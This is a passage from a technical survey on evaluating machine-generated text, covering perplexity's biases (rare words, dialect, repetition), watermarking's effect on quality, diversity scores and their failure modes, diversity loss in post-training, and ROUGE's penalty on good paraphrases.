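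Punctuation had a large effect too. Removing only the last punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690.2. (The original average differs from the one in the table because this test used a different selection of passages and included very short ones.) Dropping a full stop hardly bothers a reader, but it raises the average surprisal of a short sentence by removing a mark that is usually easy to predict.

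Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing outputs of similar length and measuring repetition separately. Correcting for a text's subject and its author's style is harder.

### Rare words

Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, compare "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Both are equally fluent, but a scoring model will usually find "Tuvalu" less likely because the word is rarer in its training text. They propose correcting for this with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which linguists had already used to predict how natural a sentence sounds:

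SLOR = [log p(sentence) − log p_u(sentence)] / number of tokens

Here p(sentence) is the sentence's probability under the scoring model, and p_u(sentence) is the probability it would have if every token were drawn at its overall frequency, regardless of context. The difference measures how much context helps predict the words. A higher score is better, unlike with perplexity.

Suppose a scoring model gives "He is a citizen of" a log-probability of −10, and the five words have a combined log-frequency of −25. The table shows invented figures for three possible endings and treats each word as one token.

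| Last word | Probability in context | Overall frequency | Perplexity of the sentence | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 10.2 | 3.27 |
| Tuvalu | 0.00002 | 0.0000002 | 32.1 | 3.27 |
| Mars | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 32.1 | 2.50 |

The words "citizen of" make both "France" and "Tuvalu" 100 times as likely as usual, so the two sentences get the same SLOR, although their perplexities differ by a factor of three. They don't make "Mars" any more likely, so that sentence scores lower. SLOR removes the penalty for words that are rare in general but keeps the penalty for words that are unexpected in their context. A true and surprising statement made of common words would still score badly.

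SLOR's subtraction resembles the one that Li and colleagues used to steer their chatbot away from "I don't know". They subtracted the probability of the whole reply, calculated without the message it answered, but SLOR subtracts only the frequencies of single words. A stock phrase such as "I don't know" can therefore get a high SLOR, because each word is easy to predict from the ones before it.

Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on 2,955 outputs from four programs that shorten text. Three to five people had rated each output's fluency from 1 to 3. SLOR's correlation with these ratings was 0.454, compared with 0.403 for average log-probability and 0.325 for perplexity. Average log-probability and perplexity rank texts in the same order, so the difference between their correlations comes entirely from perplexity's exponential, which gives very improbable sentences enormous values. SLOR's correction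 for word frequency added only about 0.05 over average log-probability. The programs' average ratings ranged from 1.30 to 2.22, so much of the output was poor, and the gain may not carry over to competent prose.

In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020) took 50 sentences from Wikipedia and made 200 more by translating each one into Czech, Spanish, German and French and back. Crowd workers rated how natural each sentence sounded on a four-point scale. The table gives the correlation between those ratings and the scores from three left-to-right models, first for the sentence alone and then with the three preceding Wikipedia sentences.

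| Scoring model | Average log-probability, alone | SLOR, alone | Average log-probability, with context | SLOR, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDLM | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| XLNet | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.75. SLOR, which corrects for word frequency, helped all three models when they scored a sentence alone, and TDLM, a small model trained only on Wikipedia, did best. But context helped GPT-2 far more than SLOR did, and once GPT-2 had the preceding sentences, SLOR added almost nothing. For a researcher using GPT-2, supplying the prompt or source document is therefore probably a better remedy than SLOR, and it is also simpler.

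SLOR has performed poorly elsewhere. Lau and colleagues got a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-2 without context using a gentler length correction that ignored word frequency. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR did not perform well with its models either.

A likely reason is that SLOR corrects too much. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced its fixed formula with one that has two adjustable numbers:

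score = [log p(sentence) − β log p_u(sentence) + γ] / number of tokens

SLOR is the special case where β is 1 and γ is 0. The researchers fitted both numbers to people's ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, separately for models of different sizes. The best β was always below 1, so SLOR raises the scores of sentences with rare words too much. If used to measure quality, it could favour writers just for using obscure words.

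The best β also fell as models got larger. Tjuatja and colleagues explain that larger models predict rare words better from context, so their probabilities need less correction. All the models still needed a considerable frequency correction. The adjustable formula raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR, with the biggest gains for the largest models.

Even with a correction such as SLOR, probability separates good sentences from bad ones poorly unless the sentences are otherwise alike. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80 percent of closely matched pairs. But when the researchers pooled unrelated sentences, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. A random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75 percent of the time, even with SLOR.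 This fits the success of the Scribendi Score, which compares each sentence with its corrected version.

### Dialect

A scoring model can also mark down a whole way of writing that was rare in its training text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) paired tweets in African-American English with equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English. GPT-2 Medium's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets.

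The paired tweets have nearly the same meaning, so the gap can't come from one set being more informative. Most of it probably comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the dialect, although more varied spelling could explain some of it. SLOR might correct for unusual spellings, but not for common words in an order the model rates as unlikely.

Xu and colleagues mainly studied how this gap changes when researchers make a model less toxic. They altered GPT-2 Medium in several ways and measured each altered model's perplexity on the held-out tweets. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on inoffensive White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

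Another method, GeDi, combines the model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller model. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio between the two dialects' perplexities rose from about 3 to almost 400. They blame the data behind these methods. Annotators who don't know African-American English often label it toxic, and many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity.

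The models' writing got worse too. Xu and colleagues gave them the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English, and had them write 30 more tokens for each. Three crowd workers compared each continuation with one from unaltered GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, and all but one made the text less fluent. Ratings for fluency, style and staying on topic were consistently lower for the African-American English prompts. Workers preferred GeDi, one of the methods, for staying on topic only half as often with those prompts as with the White-Aligned ones.

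Held-out perplexity was therefore a correct warning here, because it measured how well the altered models predicted people's real tweets. Generative perplexity could easily have been misleading. If GPT-2 Medium scored the altered models' output, text in African-American English would receive a threefold perplexity penalty, larger than the average rise in any of the steering papers. A model that stopped using the dialect would avoid this penalty, so its score would improve.

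### Names and facts newer than the scoring model

An old scoring model should have similar trouble with people, products and events that appeared after its training text ended. GPT-2's training text ends in 2017, so it doesn't include "Covid-19". The model can still score the name, because its vocabulary includes fragments that can spell any word, but it would give the name a low probability after "a vaccine against". The penalty would be greatest at the first mention, since the model could predict later mentions from the earlier text. None of the studies of rare words or dialect isolates this effect, so its size is uncertain.

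SLOR might not help much, because it corrects for the frequency of tokens. A new name can consist of tokens that are common in other words, so SLOR would treat it as an odd combination of familiar pieces rather than as a rare word.

An old model can also score a false statement better than a true one. A model trained on text from 2017 would probably assign "Queen Elizabeth" a higher probability than "King Charles" after "Britain's monarch", so a text that was years out of date would get the better score. To measure the effect of a model's age, researchers could score the same recent articles with two models of equal size whose training text ended in different years.

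### The carrot and the sock

In their steering study, Macocco and colleagues used a scoring model with 13 billion parameters and found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency. They compared five ways of making a model write about a given concept, such as carrots: telling it in the prompt to specialize in the concept, fine-tuning it on 400 sentences about the concept, and three steering methods. They tested each method on the raw text-predictor and assistant versions of four models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. For each combination of concept, model version and method, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens.

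Perplexity was low when steering made raw models repeat the concept's name, and high for elaborate fine-tuned writing such as the sentence about the sock. Macocco and colleagues give the perplexities of five short continuations:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated several times | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot plant and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
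| The opening of a story about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The lowest-quality text has the best score. The carrot question is grammatical, but it scores worst because it is very short and uses "carrot" in an unusual way. The plain sentences and the rabbit story are both fluent, but the story's perplexity is more than three times as high.

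These two errors probably explain why the correlation was zero rather than weak. It was calculated from 48 averages, each for one combination of model and method. Repetitive steered models had low perplexity and low fluency, while assistants, especially fine-tuned ones, tended to write short answers with a rich vocabulary, which had high perplexity and high fluency. These would cancel out cases where high perplexity did mean bad writing. Perplexity might still track fluency among outputs from a single model and method. But a researcher choosing between methods by perplexity could easily have picked repetitive steering over fine-tuning, although fine-tuning was better at both introducing the concept and keeping the text fluent.

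The type-token ratio did far better than perplexity, with a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. This simple count of different words probably did well because the main damage was repetition, which it measures directly. The judge's instructions also gave "repetitive" as an example of text that is not fluent. Length may have helped too, since short texts have higher type-token ratios and the assistants, which wrote fluently, often gave short answers. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage from better steering methods.

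The study used an LLM judge to measure fluency. The judge's agreement with the researchers' own ratings, corrected for chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. That is respectable but leaves room for error. The researchers also instructed the judge to ignore how informative the text was. The result is therefore good evidence that perplexity can fail as a measure of fluency, which is how steering papers use it, but it doesn't show whether the high-perplexity text was more informative.

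### Whether a larger scoring model helps

Repetition lowers perplexity even when the scoring model is larger. *WeaveMark* (2026), which scored text with Gemma-2-9B, warns that passages in which the generator copied its own earlier words had artificially low perplexity. Repeated text is predictable, so a better model will also give it a high probability.

A larger model should help more with rare words and names, because it predicts them better from context. It would still penalize a specific word for the information the word carries. Better prediction of rare words can also make a model less like a human reader.

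People usually read unexpected words more slowly, so psychologists use surprisal to predict how long readers spend on each word. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much its surprisal improved a prediction based on simpler facts, such as a word's length and position.

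In every model family, surprisal from the smallest model improved predictions of reading time the most, and each larger model did worse than the one before it. The larger models' surprisal was too low on names, so it underestimated how long people spent reading them. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models have memorized sequences from far more text than anyone could read, and so assign high probability to names that surprise people.

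Later work supports this explanation. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that larger models were at the greatest disadvantage on the rarest words. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), the effect persists when models aren't trained on the texts that people read in the experiments, so prior exposure to those texts doesn't explain it. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cautions that researchers still don't fully understand the cause.

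The amount of training matters as well as size. Oh and Schuler's follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), found that most models of contemporary size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. By one estimate, GPT-2 was trained on about 15 billion, so even GPT-2 was probably trained past the point where it would best predict reading times.

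These findings support using small scoring models only if the score is meant to measure how hard a text is to read. A reader may pause at "Tromsø" and still be glad to learn where someone moved. A small model's surprisal reflects that pause better than a large model's does, but the same surprisal gives the specific sentence a worse score.

Tjuatja and colleagues found that larger models better match people's judgments of whether a sentence sounds natural. They suggest that a word's rarity slows people down as they read but matters less when they judge the whole sentence. So no single model size is best for predicting both reading speed and naturalness judgments, and neither of these measures whether a text is worth reading.

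### Watermarked text

Watermarking offers another test of whether perplexity tracks quality. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognize machine-written text. Software usually adds it by influencing which tokens a model picks, so researchers need to know whether it makes the writing worse.

Singh and Zou (2023), in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, argue that perplexity can miss the loss of quality that watermarking causes. They had Llama-2-7B complete about 1,000 passages with and without a watermark that favours a changing, pseudo-random quarter of the vocabulary. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the unwatermarked text 67.4 percent of the time and the watermarked text 25.5 percent. It marked the watermarked text down most clearly for coherence, but also for depth and use of examples, both of which bland text lacks.

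The judge's preference was almost the same, 67.5 to 25.3 percent, with a second watermark designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged. If it worked as intended, average perplexity should barely change, so it wouldn't reflect whatever the judge noticed. But such a watermark shouldn't make the writing worse either. The result may come from a bias in an early judge, or from how Singh and Zou ran the watermark, using one fixed key for every text.

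Perplexity can miss factual errors. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (2025) illustrates this with answers to school mathematics problems. A watermark that changes one crucial token can ruin an answer without making it less fluent, so the answer's perplexity hardly changes.

A judge model sometimes prefers watermarked text. *Look It Up* (2026) tests a watermark that hides a longer message in the text. When the assistant version of Gemma 4 31B compared pairs of product reviews and social media posts and picked the more human-sounding one, it chose the watermarked text slightly more often. It sometimes criticized the unwatermarked text for formal or "corporate" phrasing, and occasionally picked the watermarked text for being more conversational.

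Corporate phrasing is often predictable, so perplexity could easily favour the blander text in a comparison like this one. But the judge rated only how human the text seemed, and a review can sound as if a real customer wrote it without containing any useful information about the product.

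## Whether a diversity score repairs the fault

A generator can improve its generative perplexity by narrowing its output, so an obvious remedy is to report a diversity score as well. Many papers now do this, and those on diffusion models usually report unigram entropy, which falls when a text keeps repeating a few words. A model with low perplexity and roughly human entropy appears to pass both checks.

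Franca and Tong tested this pair of scores by building four generators that need no training and can't write a sentence. Each works only from counts of common tokens or phrases in a collection of text:

- Top-k draws every token independently from the k most common ones, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror-k does the same for the first half of a text, then copies that half to make the second.
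- Periodic-k, whose 400-token version appeared earlier, prints the k most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over. Every output is identical.
- Phrase bank-m strings together five-token phrases, drawn at random from the m most common.

They took 1,024 texts from each of these generators and each of twelve trained models, eleven of them diffusion models, and computed perplexity with GPT-2 Large. The table gives some of the results for web text. Self-BLEU is 1 if all outputs are the same, and MAUVE is 1 if a collection matches human text. The last column gives each generator's average rank among all 16 on six measures of distance from human text, including MAUVE.

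| Source | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 | – |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 | 2.58 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 | 4.00 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 | 5.08 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 | 12.00 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 15.08 |
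| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 13.17 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 | 13.50 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 | 15.58 |

Periodic-400's output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and continues in the same way. It has a higher unigram entropy than any trained model, and only one trained model has a lower perplexity. The fault is obvious from its Self-BLEU and MAUVE scores.

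A list of unrelated words probably gets such a low perplexity because it repeats. A 400-token list runs about two and a half times in a text of 1,024 tokens, and GPT-2 can predict the second round from the first. If it predicted every repeat perfectly, a perplexity of 19.6 for the whole text would imply a perplexity of about 2,000 for the first round. Repetition doesn't lower unigram entropy. After a whole number of rounds, the entropy equals the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of about 240 tokens would match the entropy of human web text. Franca and Tong also tried lists of other lengths. Those with entropies in the range of the trained models had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below that of human writing.

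On web text, only Periodic-400 and Mirror-5000 match trained models on both scores, though Franca and Tong present all four generators as doing so. Phrase bank-5000 and Top-64 have lower entropy than every trained model, so a reader could have told them apart from trained models by checking the entropy column.

Self-BLEU has the opposite weakness. It exposes Periodic-400 but gives Mirror-5000 almost the same value as human text, because Mirror's outputs differ from one another and the copying happens inside each one. Franca and Tong therefore also computed position-wise entropy, H_pos. They took the first token of every output and calculated the entropy of that set, did the same at each later position, and averaged the results. For Periodic-400, H_pos is zero. For texts of L tokens, it is related to the entropy of the generator's whole texts, H(G), by:

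H(G) = L × H_pos − TC

Total correlation (TC) measures how strongly tokens at different positions depend on one another. Both grammar and copying create such dependence. Mirror has the same position-wise entropy as a generator that draws every token independently from the same words, although it makes only half as many free choices. When Franca and Tong divided perplexity by exp(H_pos), Periodic-400 lost its advantage, but Mirror-5000 scored better than every trained diffusion model.

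Subtracting H(G) itself would avoid this problem, but no practical sample is large enough to estimate it. If all 1,024 texts in a sample are different, the simplest estimate of H(G) is log 1,024, whether the generator could produce a million texts or a trillion.

### Which trained model comes first

Trained models can have the same fault. CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity of the twelve trained models and nearly human unigram entropy, but its text was the furthest from human text. Unigram entropy can't detect that its outputs were much more alike than those of the other trained models, none of which had a Self-BLEU above 0.137.

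Human readers gave perplexity more support. In 300 usable comparisons, nine people read pairs of 35-word openings, drawn from the twelve trained models and from human text, and picked the more fluent and coherent opening in each pair. Franca and Tong converted these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The ratings are rough because each source appeared in fewer than 50 comparisons. Human text came only third, behind the diffusion models ELF-M and Plaid.

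The ranking of the twelve models by Nemotron, Franca and Tong's preferred LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. Perplexity does about as well, with a correlation of 0.66, which rises to 0.89 when CoBit-M is excluded. Ranking the models by unigram entropy, with higher entropy counted as better, gives a correlation of −0.66. The two models with the highest entropy, MDLM and SEDD, had the lowest human ratings.

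Among trained models, perplexity seems to track what people notice in a short passage, though ratings of single passages can't show a loss of variety. Researchers who replaced perplexity with unigram entropy would probably be worse off.

Measures of distance from human text are also uncertain because their results depend on the encoder. Franca and Tong combined four distance formulas, including MAUVE's, with five encoders. When the encoder was the same, the formulas ranked the generators almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.97. Changing the encoder affected the rankings far more, and ELF-M, the model people liked best, lost seven places as a result.

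Franca and Tong developed a measure based on compression, which doesn't need an encoder. They fitted one compressor to human text and another to a model's text, then counted the extra bits each needed to encode new text from the other source. The compressor fitted to human text needed 0.050 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's text, while the one fitted to ELF-M's text needed 0.181 for human text. ELF-M therefore writes realistic text but covers less of what people write. The compressors use at most the previous two and a half bytes, so the comparison covers spelling and short letter sequences and can't detect a lack of ideas.

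In an earlier version of their paper, Franca and Tong recommended only comparisons with human text. The revision of October 2026 recommends two groups of measures. The first is an LLM judge's pairwise ratings, reported with unigram and position-wise entropy. The second is four measures of distance from human text: MAUVE, the compression measure, one based on hand-chosen features of the text, and one based on a scoring model's gradients (the adjustments that training on the text would make). Franca and Tong acknowledge that the two entropies still fail to detect Mirror, though the distance measures do detect it. The paper gives no rule for combining the results, so two teams could draw different conclusions from the same numbers.

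### Why two scores per output are not enough

Perplexity and unigram entropy both score each output separately and average the results. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves that no pair of scores computed this way can rule out collapse. Position-wise entropy and Self-BLEU instead compare outputs with one another.

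A generator achieves a best trade-off between the two scores if no other generator could improve its average on one without making the other worse. The theorem states that for every best trade-off, some generator with at most two different outputs has exactly the same averages.

In the proof, each possible text x is a point with coordinates f(x) and g(x). A generator's average scores also form a point, which is a weighted average of the text points and so lies within the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. A point strictly inside the polygon can't be a best trade-off, because a small move in the right direction would improve both scores. Every best trade-off therefore lies on an edge or at a corner. Each edge joins two texts, and a generator can reach any point on it by producing those two texts in the right proportions.

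Suppose researchers want the lowest possible perplexity from a generator whose average unigram entropy is at least 5.48, the human value. When all possible texts are plotted by average surprisal and entropy, suppose two of them are the ends of the edge that crosses 5.48 on the low-surprisal side of the convex hull. The first has an average surprisal of 2.0 nats and an entropy of 5.2, and the second has 3.0 and 5.9. A generator that prints the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent has an average entropy of 5.48 and a perplexity of 11. No generator that meets the entropy requirement can have a lower perplexity, however many different texts it writes.

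The same reasoning extends to more scores. With three per output, three texts are always enough, so adding a judge's rating of each output to perplexity and entropy would not fix the problem. A good result on such scores is no evidence that a trained model hasn't collapsed to two outputs, though the theorem doesn't imply that trained models do collapse this way.

### Comparing whole curves

*Generative Frontiers* keeps perplexity and unigram entropy but reports them as a curve instead of a single pair of numbers. Researchers sample each model at a range of temperatures and plot the perplexity and entropy at each one. They can then compare two models at the same entropy or the same perplexity.

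The method relies on generative cross-entropy being the sum of a model's entropy and its divergence from the scoring model. If two models have the same perplexity, the one with higher entropy must therefore have the smaller divergence. If one model has lower perplexity than another at every entropy level, it is also closer to the scoring model at every level.

This stops a team from winning simply by sampling at a lower temperature, but it doesn't always produce a winner. The paper compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, mainly in the range where most human web texts fall, between 5.2 and 5.7 nats. Duo did best when the researchers matched the entropy of human text, and CANDI did best when they matched its perplexity.

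The comparison is valid only if unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as H(G), the entropy of their whole texts. *Generative Frontiers* defends this assumption by arguing that unigram entropy approximates the average entropy at each position, which sets an upper limit on H(G). Periodic-400 is a counterexample, because its unigram entropy is high while its average entropy at each position and its H(G) are both zero. An upper limit also doesn't determine how generators rank, because a generator's H(G) can be far below its limit. The assumption may hold well enough when one model's temperature changes a little, but CoBit-M suggests that it can fail when trained models are compared with each other.

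The curves may also miss real improvement. For all three models, the curve after 50,000 training steps nearly coincided with the curve after a million. *Generative Frontiers* concludes that 50,000 steps are probably enough to try out a new method, but acknowledges that generative perplexity may be too coarse to detect what the models gained from the other 950,000.

### When lower entropy goes with better text

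An entropy check can also reject an improvement. Amin and colleagues worked with MDLM, a masked diffusion model that fills in several tokens at each step, choosing each one independently of the others. When it fills in a two-word city name, it may produce "New Angeles", so some of the variety in its output comes from errors.

Amin and colleagues left the model unchanged but made the sampler favour probable tokens more strongly by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 and going back to 32-bit arithmetic. With 64 steps, the altered sampler reached a perplexity of 41.3, compared with 107.1 for the standard one with 1,024 steps.

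To find out whether the text had really improved, they developed GroupEval, in which an LLM judge reads eight outputs from the same generator together. The judge rates each output for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from repetition. It then sorts the usable outputs into groups with the same content, treating paraphrases, and texts that differ only in the names they mention, as the same. If V of the eight are usable and p_k is the share of those in group k, then:

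diversity = 10 × (V/8) × (−Σ p_k log p_k) / log 8

Eight different outputs score 10, two groups of four score 3.33, and seven similar outputs plus one different output score 1.81. A generator with only two outputs cannot score above 3.33.

| Steps | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | Judged quality | Judged diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 → 102.2 | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
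| 64 | 154.9 → 41.3 | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 115.5 → 28.1 | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 → 21.8 | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Unigram entropy fell every time, while judged quality and judged diversity rose. Part of the rise in diversity came from a drop in the share of unusable outputs, from 13.3 to 6.6 percent with 16 steps. The usable outputs also formed more groups. Four other LLM judges agreed that quality had improved at every number of steps, but found higher diversity in only 16 of the 20 combinations of judge and number of steps. No human readers took part.

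Perplexity changed much more than quality did. With 1,024 steps, perplexity fell by a factor of almost five, while judged quality rose by only a third of a point out of ten.

In a second comparison, perplexity improved but quality did not. DiDi-Instruct is a newer diffusion model, trained to produce good text in few steps. In eight comparisons, its perplexity was between 1.5 and 4.7 times lower than MDLM's, and it was also lower every time when scored with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model than GPT-2 Large. The judge rated MDLM higher for diversity in all eight comparisons and higher for quality in seven, with a tie in the other. Each comparison used only 40 outputs per model, so the individual differences are uncertain. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated passages of sensible sentences. Mirror-5000 scores well on perplexity and unigram entropy in the same way.

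### Variety after post-training

Researchers who study assistants use diversity scores to test whether post-training narrows what a model writes. In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters to summarize text, either by fine-tuning on examples or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Reinforcement learning led to less varied summaries, whether the team compared words or embeddings, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025).

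Later work found the same tendency more widely. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that aligned models of many families and sizes produce very similar outputs.

Shypula and colleagues object that variety means little without quality, since random tokens are as varied as text can be. So they measure variety only among outputs that pass a quality check. Their clearest test uses programs, because a machine can check both quality and meaning. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify only the form of the input, and had each model write 32 programs per task. A program passes if it runs without an error on every test input and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results on every test input.

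Models also wrote stories from 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. The table compares raw text predictors with models trained on preferences. Each figure is the average difference, in standard deviations, and a positive figure means the preference-trained models were more varied.

| How the researchers measured diversity | Programs | Stories |
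|---|---|---|
| Distinct runs of four tokens | −0.77 | +1.34 |
| Difference in meaning, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.58 |
| Difference in meaning, counting quality | +1.29 | +1.53 |

So whether the same models are more or less varied than their predecessors depends on the score. The score in the middle row compares programs by their embeddings and stories by the judge's similarity ratings. Without a quality threshold, it rewards incoherence. In one comparison, a raw model had the most diverse programs by embedding, but very few of them worked.

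The first and last results can differ from what happens among good outputs. Suppose a raw model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 are different. A preference-trained model writes 28 that work, but only 12 different programs are among them. The second model supplies more usable ideas, 12 against 8, although its working programs repeat each other far more. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Among working programs, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than models fine-tuned on examples.

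The second model is the better choice for someone who wants many usable programs, but someone checking whether training has narrowed a model's range needs the comparison among working programs.

The quality-adjusted scores also have faults. As published, the pairwise formula for programs counts two programs as different if one works and the other fails. A model that wrote one working program 16 times and failed 16 times would score 0.52, while a model that wrote that working program all 32 times would score 0. The formula for stories multiplies the two quality ratings by the difference between the stories, so higher quality can hide a loss of variety. Two stories with quality ratings of 0.5 and a difference of 0.8 score 0.20, while two with ratings of 0.9 and a difference of 0.4 score 0.32.

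### Where the variety goes

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They took 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarizing news to writing stories. The family includes three types of model trained from the same raw model. "Think" models learn to reason before they answer, "Instruct" models answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models go straight from the raw model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance between outputs' embeddings, as a percentage of the raw model's average distance.

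| Route | Fine-tuning on examples | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think models lost most of their variety before they saw any preference data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the training examples, which came from only two other models. The Instruct route, which trains the fine-tuned Think model further on examples from a wider range of sources, restored some of the variety. These results are good evidence that preference training is not the only cause, but weaker evidence that the number of sources matters, because the two routes also differ in their starting points and in the kinds of examples they use. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems,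 compared with 93 percent for Think.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, using only the correct outputs. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained, so the model's correct answers had also become less varied. On mathematics, between 57 and 64 percent remained. On one programming test, less than 10 percent remained, so nearly all the lost variety was among wrong answers.

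### Length and the limits of counting words

Distinct-n also falls as a text gets longer, so a change in length can look like a change in variety. Suppose a program picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. A text of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones, for a Distinct-1 of 0.95, and a text of 1,000 words about 632, for a Distinct-1 of 0.63. The longer text scores much lower, although the program picked words the same way for both. If post-training or steering makes a model's answers longer, Distinct-n will tend to fall even if the model uses as wide a range of words as before.

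Both studies of post-training use a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). It divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected in a random draw of the same size, so both texts in the example would score about 1. But the correction wrongly treats all words as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random draw of 1,000 words should contain about 990 different ones, so the adjustment changes the score by only 1 percent. A real text of that length repeats "the" and "of" many times, and its score would still fall as it grew longer. Karouzos and colleagues found that length did not explain their ranking of models by diversity.

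The bigger problem is that a score based on word counts can rise while the texts become more alike in meaning. When Olmo 3 models wrote stories, EAD rose from 0.23 for the raw model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Another measure based on embeddings rated the 16 stories for a prompt as equivalent to 6.9 different stories for the raw model and about 2.6 for the finished one. The raw model's low EAD may partly reflect repetition, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the raw model. Even so, the finished model's stories were much alike despite their wide vocabulary.

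An LLM judge preferred the finished model's story to the raw model's in more than 97 percent of pairs, so readers who saw one story at a time would probably have been satisfied. A word-based diversity score reported alongside perplexity could have shown greater variety even while the model's stories were becoming more alike.

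## Whether overlap with reference texts penalizes better summaries

Overlap scores compare each output with a reference text for the same input, so, unlike perplexity, they don't reward a model for writing the same fluent sentence about everything. They are still the usual way to evaluate summaries. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed recent summarization papers and found that 79 percent used ROUGE and 44 percent used BERTScore.

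Suppose a newspaper reports on a bridge closure, and a journalist's reference summary is "The council has closed the old bridge after an inspection." One program copies a dull sentence from the article, "The council has made a decision about the old bridge." Another writes, "Officials shut the crossing until May because engineers found cracks." The second summary is accurate and adds the date most drivers would want to know. The reference and both summaries each have ten words, so for each summary, recall, precision and F1 are the same number.

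| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase with the date | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The copied sentence scores much higher, although it doesn't say that the bridge is closed. The paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the reference.

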